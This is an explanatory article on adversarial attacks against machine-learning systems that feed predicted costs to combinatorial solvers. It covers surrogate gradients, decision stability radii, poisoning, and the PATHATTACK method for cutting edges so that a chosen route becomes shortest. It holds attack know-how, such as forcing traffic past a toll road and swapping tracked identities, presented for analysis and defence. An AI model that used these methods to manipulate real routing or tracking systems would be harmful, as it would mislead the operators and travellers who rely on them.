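# Adversarial attacks on combinatorial solvers inside machine-learning systems

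## How a solver becomes part of a learned system, and where an attacker can act

A combinatorial solver is an algorithm that picks the best option from a finite but usually enormous set, such as the cheapest route through a road network or the best pairing of jobs with machines. In many machine-learning systems, a learned model estimates numbers that aren't known in advance (travel times, customer demand, how alike two points in two photographs are), and a solver uses them to make a decision. An adversarial attack on such a system is a change to its input, chosen to make the system produce a wrong decision or none at all.

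The usual small example is finding a route across a map. In *Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers*, Vlastelica, Paulus and colleagues (2019) generated 10,000 training images of terrain from tiles in the computer game Warcraft II. Each image shows a square grid, from 12 by 12 cells in the smallest version of the task to 30 by 30 in the largest. Each type of terrain has a fixed travel cost between 0.8 and 9.2, but the training data contain only the images and the lowest-cost route from the top-left corner to the bottom-right. A convolutional network takes an image and outputs one number per cell, and Dijkstra's algorithm, the classic shortest-path method, uses those numbers as costs to compute a route.

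On new maps, the route had the lowest possible true cost 96.0% of the time on the smallest grid and 94.0% on the largest. An ordinary image network without a solver fitted at least 95% of its training maps at every size, but scored only 23.0% on new maps at 12 by 12 and 0% at 30 by 30. With the solver, the network only has to recognise terrain because the algorithm finds the route.

Other teams then used the Warcraft task, first for training methods and later for attacks. *Differentiating Through Integer Linear Programs with Quadratic Regularization and Davis-Yin Splitting* (2023) points out that the true costs in this task take only four well-separated values, so a rough estimate is often good enough. Costs on a real road network vary continuously, so results from the Warcraft maps may not carry over.

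### The general form

Write z for the input, m for the predictor and m(z) for the predicted costs. The whole system is then the chain

z → m(z) → x*(m(z))

where x*(ĉ) is the allowed solution x that makes the total ĉ·x smallest. Each entry of x is 0 or 1, for "leave this item out" or "take it", and ĉ·x adds up the predicted costs of the items taken. The solver in this position is an optimisation layer.

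For a shortest path, x has one entry per edge of the graph:

minimise Σ cₑxₑ, with every xₑ equal to 0 or 1,

subject to a balance at every node: chosen edges leaving minus chosen edges entering must equal 1 at the start, −1 at the destination and 0 everywhere else. (The Warcraft costs sit on cells, but charging each step the cost of the cell it enters gives the same problem.)

The assignment problem pairs the items of two sets one to one. Here xᵢⱼ is 1 if item i of the first set goes with item j of the second:

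minimise Σ cᵢⱼxᵢⱼ, with Σⱼ xᵢⱼ = 1 for every i and Σᵢ xᵢⱼ = 1 for every j.

In both problems, x can be allowed to take any value between 0 and 1. The allowed region is then a polytope (a solid with flat faces) whose corners are all 0-1 solutions. A linear cost always reaches its minimum at some corner, so both problems can be solved as linear programs, for which fast exact algorithms exist. The travelling-salesman problem has no such convenient form. Vlastelica and colleagues also trained a network around this problem, using Gurobi, a commercial integer-programming solver, to solve it.

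### Regret

Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, proposed judging a prediction by the decision it leads to. Their measure, which they call the SPO loss and which most later work calls regret, is the true cost of the chosen decision minus the true cost of the best one:

regret = c·x*(ĉ) − c·x*(c)

with c the true costs and ĉ the predicted ones. When several solutions tie under the predicted costs they count the worst of them. If they counted the best, a model could reach zero regret by predicting zero for everything.

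In a small example, two routes lead from a start s to a destination t, one through a and one through b. The true costs are 2 for s→a, 4 for a→t, 3 for s→b and 5 for b→t, so the route through a costs 6 and the route through b costs 8. If the predictor gets two edges wrong, with 5.5 for a→t and 4 for b→t, the predicted totals are 7.5 and 7. The solver then picks the route through b, and the regret is 8 − 6 = 2.

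Now suppose instead that the predictor doubles every cost. The squared error is 54, compared with 3.25 before, but the totals are 12 and 16, so the solver picks a and the regret is zero. A large prediction error therefore doesn't help an attacker unless it reverses the order of two totals.

### Two ways to train the predictor

Two-stage learning fits m to recorded costs, typically by squared error, and runs the solver afterwards. Decision-focused learning trains m on the quality of the resulting decision. Schiffer, Hoppe and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference with a delivery example in *Combinatorial Optimization Augmented Machine Learning*. Squared error penalizes a 5% underestimate of demand and a 5% overestimate equally, but the underestimate may mean that the load doesn't fit and a second truck has to go out, while the overestimate only leaves a little space empty.

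Elmachtoub and Grigas show the effect with 20 data points and two parallel edges whose costs depend nonlinearly on one feature. Two straight lines fitted by least squares follow the points closely but cross in the wrong place, so the solver picks the wrong edge over a range of inputs. Two lines fitted to minimize regret look nothing like the data but lead to no wrong decisions on the training set. Any pair that crosses where the feature is between 0.8 and 0.9 does equally well. *Melding the Data-Decisions Pipeline* (2018), by its own account the first work to train predictors for combinatorial decisions, also reports that decisions often improve while standard measures of accuracy get worse.

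Liu (2026) explains in the tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* that decision-focused learning has an advantage over plain prediction when the model class cannot represent the true relationship, as when a straight line is fitted to curved data. When the class contains the true model, plain prediction can learn faster from the same data, because the step from costs to a decision discards much of the information in each record.

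The choice of training method also affects security. Schiffer and colleagues describe the numbers that a decision-focused network passes to its solver as latent "knobs", which need not stand for real costs or demands. In a two-stage system, an operator can flag a predicted travel time that looks absurd. That check is much less useful in a decision-focused system, where odd-looking numbers may be normal. This is an inference from the training objective, not a measured result.

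### The zero gradient and four ways round it

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, in which the trainer computes how the loss changes when each weight changes slightly and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. In decision-focused learning, that calculation has to pass through the solver. Because there are finitely many routes, the space of possible cost vectors divides into regions, one per route, and the solver's output is constant inside each region. In the example above, the solver returns b as long as the predicted total through b is the smaller one. Lowering a→t from 5.5 to 5.4 changes nothing, but lowering it below 5 changes the whole route. The true gradient is therefore zero inside every region, which gives the trainer no direction in which to adjust the weights. On the boundaries between regions, which take up no volume, the gradient does not exist.

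Researchers replace the solver's gradient with a surrogate. The two-route example, where the predicted totals are 7.5 and 7 and the better route goes through a, is small enough to work through each technique by hand.

Blackbox differentiation is the method of Vlastelica and colleagues. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the solution x. The trainer pushes the costs in the direction g, calls the solver a second time, and compares the two solutions:

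surrogate gradient = −(1/λ) · [ x*(ĉ) − x*(ĉ + λg) ]

In the Warcraft task the loss is the Hamming distance, the number of entries in which the returned route differs from the correct one, so in the small example g is −1 on the two edges through a and +1 on the two through b. With λ = 1 the shifted totals are 5.5 and 9, the second call returns the route through a, and the surrogate gradient is +1 on the edges through a and −1 on the others. A descent step then lowers the predicted costs on the better route and raises them on the worse one. With λ = 0.1 the shifted totals are 7.3 and 7.2, both calls return the route through b, and the gradient is zero again. So λ must be large enough to change the solver's answer; Vlastelica and colleagues used 20 for the Warcraft maps. They prove that their formula is the exact gradient of a continuous function that bridges the jumps in the loss, with the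 loss replaced by its linear approximation at the current solution. A larger λ makes the bridges wider and the function less faithful to the loss. Sahoo, Paulus and colleagues (2022), in *Backpropagation through Combinatorial Algorithms*, later dropped the second solver call and passed −g back, after removing the parts of the update that cannot affect the solution. They report results competitive with the earlier methods on several tasks.

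Elmachtoub and Grigas put a better-behaved loss, SPO+, in place of regret:

SPO+ = maxₓ (c − 2ĉ)·x + 2ĉ·x*(c) − c·x*(c)

The SPO+ loss is convex in the predicted costs and never smaller than the regret, just as the hinge loss of support vector machines is an upper bound on the number of classification errors. A usable slope (a subgradient) is 2[x*(c) − x*(2ĉ − c)], which again takes one solver call once the trainer has stored x*(c). In the example, SPO+ is 3 and the regret is 2, and the slope is +2 on the edges through a and −2 on those through b. The method needs the true costs of the training examples, whereas blackbox differentiation can work from correct routes alone. Elmachtoub and Grigas proved that, given full knowledge of the data distribution, minimising SPO+ also minimises regret if the costs are continuous and symmetric about their mean. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart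 Predict-then-Optimize Method* (Liu and Grigas, 2021) extended this result by bounding the excess regret that can remain for a given excess SPO+ loss.

Berthet, Blondel and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Differentiable Perturbed Optimizers*, add random noise Z to the costs and average the solutions:

x_ε(ĉ) = average of x*(ĉ + εZ)

With independent standard normal noise on each of the four edges and ε = 1, the solver picks the route through a in about 40% of draws. Lowering the prediction for a→t by 0.1 raises this to about 42%. The average solution changes smoothly even though the single solution did not change, and its rate of change is bounded, which defenders have also used. In practice the trainer estimates the average from a few noisy solves. The gradient of a matching loss, the Fenchel–Young loss, with respect to the costs is the correct solution minus the averaged one. On the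 Warcraft maps, Berthet and colleagues used a single noisy solve per training step, and the network predicted the shortest paths on test maps accurately after a few passes through the data. *Decision-Focused Learning for Multistage Stochastic Programs* (2026) applies the technique to repair scheduling in power networks.

The last technique changes the problem itself. One version adds a quadratic term, so that the solver minimises ĉ·x + (γ/2)‖x‖² and may return fractions. With γ = 1, the answer in the example is 37.5% of the route through a and 62.5% of the route through b, and small changes in cost shift these shares slightly. The term must not be too weak. Below γ = 0.25, the answer in this example is entirely b and the gradient vanishes again.

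Sinkhorn normalisation is the common choice for matching. *SuperGlue* (Sarlin, DeTone and colleagues, 2019) matches points between two photographs of a scene. A network predicts a score for every possible pair, and finding the matching with the highest total score is an assignment problem with the sign reversed. *SuperGlue* solves it approximately by taking the exponential of each score, then alternately dividing rows and columns by their sums for 100 rounds. With two points on each side and scores of 2 for the right pairs and 1 for the wrong ones, this gives 0.73 for each right pair and 0.27 for each wrong one. An extra "dustbin" row and column absorb points that are visible in only one photograph.

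These basic techniques have many variants. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, 2023) compares eleven methods on seven problems, and Liu lists several newer surrogate losses.

An attacker who has the network's weights can hold them fixed and propagate the surrogate gradient used in training back to the image's pixels. The solver's flatness therefore offers little protection. SuperGlue is even more exposed because it solves the smoothed problem in deployment, so an attacker can compute true gradients without a surrogate.

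### Points of entry

The chain from z to x*(m(z)) has three places where an outsider can reach in.

The most obvious place to attack is the raw input. In the Warcraft task, the attacker changes pixels, which changes the predicted costs and may change the route. Such an attack on a finished system is called an evasion attack. Because it works through the network, the attacker cannot set costs at will and can only push them in directions that small changes to the image allow.

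A poisoning attack comes earlier and alters the recorded costs, example routes, or accompanying inputs in the training data. The size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. Liu describes a choice between a road with a fixed cost of 1 and a road whose cost depends on a feature such as the weather. Adding 5 to the uncertain cost wherever the feature is below 1 is a large shift by any standard statistical distance, but it does not change the best decision rule. Observations near the point where the two roads cost the same carry most of the information about the decision, so a decision-focused model is probably most sensitive to corruption there. A two-stage model is also vulnerable to corruption far from that point, because a false record there still tilts a least-squares line and so moves the point where the predicted costs are equal.

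The third place an attacker can act is the graph or the constraints that the solver receives along with the costs. An attacker might add a false road closure to a map, delete an edge or tighten a capacity limit, all without touching the network. This isn't possible in the Warcraft task, since the grid is part of the program. In other systems, even someone who controls only the input may be able to change the constraints. In the general form that Schiffer and colleagues use, the set of allowed decisions depends on the same context that feeds the network, and Sahoo and colleagues cite work in which the network learns the constraints as well as the costs.

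### Aims and access

An attacker's least specific aim is to raise the cost of the solver's decision, and any decision with large regret will do. Measuring regret requires the true costs, which an attacker often lacks, but the system's predictions on the unaltered input are a natural substitute. An attacker may instead want the solver to return a specific solution, such as a route past a particular street corner. This is harder because the chosen route has to beat every other route, whereas an attacker who only wants to raise the cost needs some bad route to beat the good ones.

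In matching, an attacker usually aims for a wrong pairing, such as two objects exchanging identities. If every item must have a partner, one wrong pair changes at least one other, because the displaced partner must be matched elsewhere. Dustbins like SuperGlue's loosen this constraint by letting a point go unmatched.

An attacker may instead try to prevent the solver from returning a usable answer. The attack can make the constraints contradict each other, cause the numerical method inside the layer to break down, or create an instance so hard that the solver runs until the result is no longer useful. Which of these is possible depends on where the attacker enters the system. In the Warcraft task, an attacker who changes the image can make the route worse but can't stop the solver from returning one, because Dijkstra's algorithm always finds a valid route on a fixed grid with finite, non-negative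 costs.

Attacks also depend on how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute true or surrogate gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs. (In "blackbox differentiation", the term describes only the solver, and the trainer has full access to the network.) Black-box access to a system that ends in an exact solver gives the attacker unusually little information. An image classifier often returns a confidence score that changes gradually with the input, whereas a route planner that returns only its route keeps returning the same one until the costs cross a boundary and the route changes abruptly.

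## How far costs must move before a path or a matching changes

An attack on predicted costs changes the decision only if it moves them into a region of cost space where a different solution is optimal. For a shortest path or an assignment, the distance to the nearest such region depends only on the costs and the allowed solutions, so anyone who has the predicted costs can compute it without knowing anything about the network that produced them.

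A solution x is optimal for a cost vector c when c·x ≤ c·y for every other allowed solution y. Each of these conditions is linear in c, so the cost vectors that satisfy all of them form a convex cone, which contains every positive multiple of each of its points. Inside this cone, the solver's answer stays the same. Friedlander (2026), in *Smoothed analysis of stability radii for the assignment problem*, calls such regions optimality cones. Together they cover all of cost space, and they overlap only where two solutions tie.

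### The decision radius

Suppose an attacker may change every cost by at most ε, up or down. Let x be the present solution, y a rival, and d(x, y) the number of entries in which they differ. The gap between them is c·y − c·x. Entries that x and y share add the same amount to both totals and drop out. Each of the other d(x, y) entries can shrink the gap by at most ε, so the gap can fall to (c·y − c·x) − ε·d(x, y) and no lower. The attacker reaches that value by raising every cost that only x pays and lowering every cost that only y pays. So x is sure to stay optimal exactly as long as ε is no larger than

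decision radius = minimum over all rivals y of (c·y − c·x) / d(x, y)

Friedlander gives a full proof for assignments and credits the formula to Sotskov, Leontev and Gordeev, who published it in 1995. Operations researchers call the quantity the stability radius.

Take two routes that share no edge, one with edge costs (2, 2) and the other with (1.5, 1.5, 1.6). The totals are 4 and 4.6, the gap is 0.6, and the routes differ in five edges, so the radius is 0.6/5 = 0.12. At that size of change the first route rises to 4.24 and the second falls to 4.24. For an assignment with costs

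[[1, 2], [2, 2.5]]

the diagonal pairing costs 3.5 and the other costs 4. They differ in all four entries, which gives a radius of 0.5/4 = 0.125.

The solution that sets the radius need not be the second-best one. A third route with six edges that cost 0.8 each has a total of 4.8, the worst of the three. But it differs from the first route in eight edges, so the 0.8 gap between their totals can be closed by changing each of those edges by 0.1, which is less than 0.12.

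In the earlier example, the predicted totals were 7.5 and 7 and the routes differed in four edges, so the radius is 0.125. Blackbox differentiation failed with λ = 0.1 because it moved each cost by only 0.1, less than the radius. The radius also explains why the quadratic term had no effect below γ = 0.25, which is twice the radius. Friedlander proves that this factor of two holds for every assignment problem with a unique best solution.

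Classical sensitivity analysis often measures how far one cost can move while the others stay fixed, as in *Concepts of Stability in Discrete Optimization Involving Generalized Addition Operations* (Chistyakov and Pardalos, 2013). In the two-route example, the cost of one edge on the chosen route can rise by 0.6 before the route changes, which is five times the radius. An attacker who alters an image usually moves many predicted costs at once, so one-at-a-time tolerances make the system look safer than it is. They suit an attacker who can change the edge costs by only a fixed total amount, because 0.6 is also the smallest total change that produces a tie.

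### Testing a given ε with one solver call

A large graph has too many alternative solutions to list. Chakravarti and Wagelmans (1997), in *Calculation of Stability Radii for Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, derived a test that avoids listing them. It raises the cost of every edge in the current solution by ε, lowers the cost of every other edge by ε, and solves the problem again. The original solution is still optimal if and only if ε is within the stability radius.

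A single cost vector is the worst case against every rival y at once. It raises the cost of each edge in the solution x by ε and lowers the cost of every other edge by ε. An edge that both solutions use adds ε to both totals, and an edge that neither uses affects neither total, so the gap changes only through the edges on which x and y differ. Each of those edges reduces the gap by ε, for a total reduction of exactly ε·d(x, y).

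With ε = 0.1, the two original routes cost 4.2 and 4.3, and the first remains optimal. With ε = 0.13, they cost 4.26 and 4.21, so the first is no longer optimal. In the assignment example, the totals are 3.8 and 3.7 with ε = 0.15, and the matching changes. The tester should compare total costs rather than solutions, because the solver may return either solution at an exact tie.

A failed test also helps to find the exact radius, because the solver returns a rival that beats the old solution. Dividing that rival's gap by its number of differing entries gives a smaller candidate for ε. With all three routes available, a test at 0.13 returns the six-edge route, whose ratio is 0.1. A test at 0.1 ends in a tie, so 0.1 is the radius. Chakravarti and Wagelmans proved that computing the radius takes polynomial time whenever solving the underlying problem does, which covers assignments and shortest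 paths with non-negative costs. For hard problems such as the travelling salesman, they cite earlier results that make a fast method unlikely even when only one cost is uncertain.

Lowering costs can make some of them negative, which Dijkstra's algorithm can't handle and many networks can't output. Chakravarti and Wagelmans therefore don't let any cost fall below zero, a limit that can only make the radius larger. They also consider changes measured as a percentage of each cost. In the two-route example, the chosen route stays the same as long as no cost changes by more than about 7%.

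A proportional measure is often better than the plain radius, which depends on the units. In *Managing Solution Stability in Decision-Focused Learning with Cost Regularization*, Spitzer and Sanson (2026) point out that multiplying all costs by ten multiplies the radius by ten but changes no decisions. Their concern is training, where the noise or shift that produces the surrogate gradient stays the same size while the scale of the predicted costs drifts. If the costs grow too large, the shift no longer changes the solution and the gradient vanishes, and if they shrink too far, the shift alone determines the solution. For security, this means we can't tell whether a network with a radius of 12 is safer than one with a radius of 0.12 until both are on a common scale.

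Large assignments have much smaller radii than the 2-by-2 example might suggest. Any two assignments of n items differ in at least 4 and at most 2n entries, so the radius lies between the gap to the second-best assignment divided by 2n and that gap divided by 4. Friedlander studies an n-by-n cost matrix with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every entry. The radius is smallest, on average, when only the noise separates the assignments. Its mean then approaches σ/(2√(2(n−1) ln n!)), which is about 0.03σ for 10 items and 0.002σ for 100. Better-separated costs give larger radii, but when a matcher chooses among hundreds of similar items, a small change in the costs will often be enough to change the assignment.

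### From costs back to the raw input

An attacker who changes pixels reaches the costs only through the predictor. Let L be the predictor's Lipschitz constant, here the largest possible change in any one predicted cost per unit of change in the input. An input change of size s then moves every cost by at most L·s, and the decision cannot change while

s ≤ decision radius / L

Suppose L is 30 and pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1. With a radius of 0.12, the route is then guaranteed to stay the same as long as no pixel changes by more than 0.004, about one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Rescaling the costs doesn't affect this limit, because it multiplies L and the radius by the same factor.

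The guarantee is usually pessimistic because L describes the steepest response to any input, and the response near a particular image may be far weaker. Engineers also rarely know L exactly. *Lipschitz Continuous Algorithms for Graph Problems* (Kumabe and Yoshida, 2022) mentions the standard upper bound, which is the product of the Lipschitz constants of the network's layers. L reaches that bound only if the direction each layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most.

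The radius is also pessimistic because it assumes that the attacker can raise all the chosen costs and lower all the others by the same amount. A real predictor may not allow that combination. If darkening the image lowers every predicted cost equally, the two-edge route in the example stays best until each edge's cost has fallen by 0.6, five times the radius. In an assignment problem, an equal change to every cost never alters the answer, because every assignment uses the same number of pairs. Bounding how fast the gap to each rival can change with the input could give a tighter guarantee, but there are usually too many rivals to treat one by one.

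### What a changed decision costs

The same counting of differing entries limits the damage. Let c be the true costs and ĉ the predicted ones, and suppose no predicted cost is off by more than ε. Let x be the truly best solution and x̂ the one that the solver chose. Then

regret = c·x̂ − c·x = ĉ·(x̂ − x) + (c − ĉ)·(x̂ − x)

The first term on the right is zero or negative, because x̂ is the cheapest solution under ĉ. In the second term, only the entries in which x̂ and x differ count, and each adds at most ε. Hence

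regret ≤ ε · d(x̂, x)

The bound can't be improved in general. If the true costs are those of the two-route example and every prediction is off by 0.12 in the worst direction, the routes tie, and a solver that picks the wrong one has a regret of 0.6, exactly 0.12 × 5. When ε is smaller than the radius of the predicted costs, the regret is zero. *Active Learning For Contextual Linear Optimization* (2023) uses this fact to judge when a prediction is reliable enough. If the prediction is farther from the nearest tie than its possible error, every cost vector within that error leads to the same decision.

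For an attack, ε must include the predictor's normal error as well as the attacker's changes. If the predicted costs are normally within e of the true costs and the attacker can move each by a further a, the regret is at most (e + a)·d(x̂, x). An attacker limited to small cost changes can therefore do only modest damage per edge, although the damage can add up over a long route.

Near-ties are the easiest decisions to flip, and flipping them does the least harm. If the second route cost 4.01 instead of 4.6, the radius would be only 0.002, but the traveller would lose just 0.01 by taking it. An operator who cares only about travel time can ignore such a flip.

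The regret bound limits only how much an attack raises the total cost, so it doesn't protect an operator who cares about which items are matched. Suppose the rows of the assignment matrix are two people in one video frame and the columns are two people in the next. If the last entry rises from 2.5 to 2.99, the two possible matchings have total costs of 3.99 and 4. Swapping the pairs then changes the total by only 0.01, but it gives each person the other's identity. Routes can have the same problem if the attacker wants a vehicle to pass a certain place and doesn't mind how long the journey takes.

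Harm from mistaken identity can be written as a kind of regret. El Balghiti, Elmachtoub and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization Bounds in the Predict-then-Optimize Framework*, show that ordinary classification fits the regret formula, with a true cost of −1 for the right class and 0 for all others, so a wrong answer has a regret of 1. A matching can be scored the same way, with a true cost of 0 for each correct pair and 1 for each wrong one, so the swap above has a regret of 2. The bound still holds but becomes nearly useless, because a tracker's predicted costs are typically distances or similarity scores, which can be far from this pattern of zeros and ones, making ε large even without an attack.

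### Graph algorithms designed to be stable

The decision radius describes one problem instance, but theorists have also studied how much an algorithm's output can change over all instances. In *Average Sensitivity of Graph Algorithms*, Varma and Yoshida (2019) defined average sensitivity as the expected number of output entries that change when a random edge is deleted from the graph. For a randomised algorithm, they compared the output distributions before and after the deletion.

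Shortest paths are unstable by this measure. Varma and Yoshida consider a ring of n nodes with the start and the destination on opposite sides, which gives two equally short routes. Deleting a random edge breaks the chosen route half the time. The algorithm must then return the other route, so the average change grows in proportion to n. Choosing the route at random doesn't help. Finding a largest possible matching is just as unstable in the worst case, but a simple randomised greedy algorithm guarantees at least half the largest size, and its output changes by at most one edge on average.

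How much a solution changes can depend as much on the algorithm as on the problem. Kruskal's and Prim's algorithms both find a minimum spanning forest, the set of edges with the lowest total weight that keeps connected nodes connected. Varma and Yoshida show that Kruskal's has an average sensitivity of at most about one edge, while Prim's, with a natural rule for breaking ties, can change a number of edges proportional to the size of the graph.

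An average over random edge deletions gives weak assurance against an attacker, who chooses which edge to delete. Varma and Yoshida defend the average by arguing that it describes about 99% of possible deletions, up to a constant factor. That is reasonable for missing data, but an attacker can look for the remaining 1%.

Kumabe and Yoshida turned to changes in edge weights and measured the worst case. Their Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of the change in the output to the total change in the weights. They proved that no deterministic shortest-path algorithm has a finite constant, even if it is allowed to return routes many times longer than the shortest. As the weights shift gradually from favouring one of two separate routes to favouring the other, the algorithm has to switch routes at some point, and an arbitrarily small change in the weights can trigger the switch.

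Randomised algorithms can avoid a sudden switch between routes by shifting probability gradually from one to the other. For shortest paths, Kumabe and Yoshida's algorithm returns a route at most 1 + α times as long as the best, with a Lipschitz constant of order (log n)³/α. They proved that no algorithm with that accuracy can have a Lipschitz constant below order 1/α, so greater accuracy brings less stability. Their algorithm for maximum-weight matching gives up much more accuracy, guaranteeing only slightly less than one eighth of the best weight. Independent random draws could still give very different routes for nearly equal weights, so Kumabe and Yoshida show how to reuse the same draws from one run to the next. Defences that certify a solver by adding random noise rely on similar smoothing.

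These guarantees come closer to limiting how much the chosen solution changes than how much worse it gets. Kumabe and Yoshida mainly measure the change in the output by the total weight of the edges that changed. If a route of length 4 is replaced by one of length 4.01 that shares no edges with it, that distance is about 8, although the new route is only 0.01 longer.

*Lipschitz Continuous Algorithms for Covering Problems* (2023) extended the approach to problems such as choosing sets of least total weight that together cover every item. *Courcelle's Theorem for Lipschitz Continuity* (2025) lists further results for cuts, dense subgraphs and packing problems, though several of these guarantees hold only for small changes to a given set of weights.

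### Where the mathematics stops for trained networks

How close a trained network's predictions lie to a border depends on the data and the training, and it has to be measured because none of these results determines it. The training loss gives a partial indication. Regret is zero whenever the decision is right, however small the margin, so training on regret alone does not push the network to widen its margins. Rearranging the formula for the SPO+ loss, the convex substitute for regret, shows that it is zero only when the predicted gap to every rival is at least half the true gap, which makes the predicted radius at least half the true one. This bound holds only for examples where the loss is zero, and training does not guarantee that for new images.

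The radius also can't show whether an attacker can reach the border. An input change smaller than the radius divided by L is guaranteed to be harmless, but a larger one may be harmless too. To show that a system is vulnerable, someone has to find an altered input that changes the decision. The regret bound is also limited in practice, because the operator doesn't know the true costs of a new instance and so can't check ε.

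The radius formula also assumes an exact solver. Some systems replace the solver with a network that builds a route or tour itself, and such a network can switch answers at costs where no two answers tie. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, mention average sensitivity as the theoretical approach to robustness, but test their neural solvers by searching for instances on which the solvers do badly.

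## Attacks that edit the graph or problem given to the solver

The decision radius covers small changes to costs. Deleting an edge amounts to a cost change of unlimited size, because a solver treats a missing edge like one with an enormous cost. On a map service, a false traffic report can have the same effect as a real closure.

An exact solver returns the best solution to whatever problem it receives, so an attacker has to build a problem whose best solution is the one they want. A heuristic, or a neural network trained to imitate a solver, can also make mistakes, and an attacker can search for small edits that cause them.

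### Making a chosen route the shortest

*PATHATTACK* (Miller, Shafi and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who wants traffic from s to t to follow a particular route, perhaps because the attacker owns a toll road on it. Every edge has a length and a removal cost. The attacker knows the whole graph and looks for the set of edges with the lowest total removal cost whose removal makes the target route strictly shorter than every other route from s to t. The paper calls this problem Force Path Cut.

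Take this small road network, where the target is s–c–t:

| Edge | Length | Removal cost |
|---|---|---|
| s–a | 1 | 2 |
| s–b | 2 | 2 |
| a–b | 2 | 1 |
| a–t | 5 | 1 |
| b–t | 2 | 1 |
| b–c | 4 | 1 |
| s–c | 4 | on the target |
| c–t | 3 | on the target |

The target route has length 7. Three routes are shorter: s–b–t with length 4, s–a–b–t with 5 and s–a–t with 6. All the others have length 9 or more, so the attacker can ignore them. The attacker has to remove at least one edge from each of the three shorter routes.

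This is a case of weighted set cover, the standard problem of finding the cheapest group of sets that together contain every item. Here the items are the competing routes, and each edge is the set of routes that use it. Removing b–t costs 1 and cuts both s–b–t and s–a–b–t. Removing s–a also cuts two routes but costs 2. The cheapest attack removes b–t and a–t for a total of 2, after which the solver correctly returns s–c–t.

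To write this as an integer program, let Δₑ be 1 if the attacker removes edge e and 0 if not:

minimise Σ cₑΔₑ, with every Δₑ equal to 0 or 1,

subject to Σ Δₑ ≥ 1 over the edges of each competing route, and Δₑ = 0 for every edge on the target.

Here cₑ is the cost of removing edge e. The program needs one constraint per competing route, and there may be too many to list. Miller and colleagues give the example of a graph in which every pair of nodes shares an edge of length 1, except that the direct edge from s to t has a length equal to the number of nodes. With 20 nodes, an attacker who wants the direct edge to be the shortest route faces more than 6 quadrillion competing routes that visit every node, plus others that visit fewer.

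PATHATTACK avoids this with constraint generation. It starts with an empty list of competitors and runs an ordinary shortest-path search. If the search finds a competitor no longer than the target, the algorithm adds it to the list, chooses edges to remove that cut every route on the list, and searches again. In the small network, the first search finds s–b–t, and the best way to cut it is to remove b–t. This also cuts s–a–b–t, so that route never enters the list. The next search finds s–a–t, and the algorithm removes a–t as well. The shortest remaining competitor, s–b–c–t, has length 9, which is longer than the target, so the attack is complete after listing two of the three routes. In the 20-node graph, a few hundred routes with two or three edges are enough to find the best attack, which removes the other 18 edges at s or at t.

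Set cover is hard to solve exactly, so PATHATTACK approximates it at each step. A greedy version keeps removing the edge that cuts the most listed routes per unit of cost. The more accurate version solves a linear-programming relaxation, in which each Δₑ can take any value between 0 and 1. The relaxed problem still allows every 0-1 choice, so its minimum can't be higher than the true minimum. In the small network, its solution is 1 for b–t and a–t and 0 for every other edge. When the solution is all whole numbers, as it is here, no attack has a lower total cost.

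The relaxed solution can contain fractions when routes overlap. Suppose edges x, y and z each have a removal cost of 1, and all other edges have removal costs too high to consider. One competing route uses x and y, another y and z, and a third x and z. The relaxed solution removes half of each edge for a total cost of 1.5, but a real attack has to remove two whole edges for a total cost of 2. PATHATTACK treats each fraction as a probability and draws several times per edge, removing the edge if any draw succeeds. With three routes on the list, it draws three times per edge, so it removes each edge with probability 7/8. About two times in three, it removes all three edges, for a total cost of 3 instead of 2. If a listed route survives or the total cost exceeds a set limit, the algorithm draws again.

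### How hard the attack is in theory and in practice

Force Path Cut is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. Miller and colleagues prove this using another NP-complete problem, that of separating three given nodes from one another by removing edges at the lowest total cost. Between each pair of the three nodes, they add a very long edge with a very high removal cost, and they make the longest of these edges the target. It can become the shortest route only if every original connection among the three nodes is gone, so an algorithm that finds the lowest-cost attack would also find the lowest-cost separation.

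*Attacking Shortest Paths by Cutting Edges* (Miller, Shafi and colleagues, 2022), a longer version of the work, strengthens the result by proving that the problem is APX-hard even when all lengths and removal costs are equal. This means that, unless P = NP, there is some factor above 1 for which no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an attack within that factor of the minimum total removal cost. PATHATTACK's guarantee is much looser. The total removal cost of its greedy version is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/|P| times the minimum, where |P| is the number of listed routes. For 1,000 routes, that is about 7.5 times.

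These worst-case results offer defenders little reassurance. In more than 20,000 runs in 2021, the linear-programming version found a provably optimal attack over 98% of the time. In 99% of the experiments, the number of competing routes on the list was at most 5% of the number of edges, or about 8,000 routes on the synthetic graphs with 160,000 edges. The real networks ranged from a Chilean power grid with 444 edges to a graph of scientific co-authors with 8.3 million. Miller and colleagues targeted the 100th, 200th, 400th and 800th shortest routes rather than near-ties for the shortest. The longer version of the paper, which added directed graphs and other types of network, reports an optimal attack in over 86% of runs.

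Miller and colleagues also tested a naive attack that repeatedly finds the current shortest route and removes the edge on it with the lowest removal cost. On road networks and regular grids, its total removal cost was only slightly higher than PATHATTACK's, and it ran about ten times faster. PATHATTACK had a much larger advantage in removal cost on clustered networks, such as the co-author graph. The naive attack probably does well on road networks because many of the best routes share the same few short edges, which also had the lowest removal costs in these experiments because removal cost was set equal to length.

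An attacker may care only that traffic crosses a certain edge or node, such as a toll bridge or a compromised router. Miller and colleagues show that this freedom in choosing the route makes the attack harder to compute. One shortcut is to run PATHATTACK with the shortest route through the bridge as its target, but this can use far more of the attacker's removal budget than necessary. The target may share an easily removed edge with many competing routes, and because PATHATTACK must not remove an edge on its target, it has to cut each competitor separately. Removing the shared edge and using a slightly different route across the bridge would use much less of the budget. Miller and colleagues therefore added a search over alternative routes. In most runs the shortcut needed no more budget than the search, and the main exceptions were again grids and road networks.

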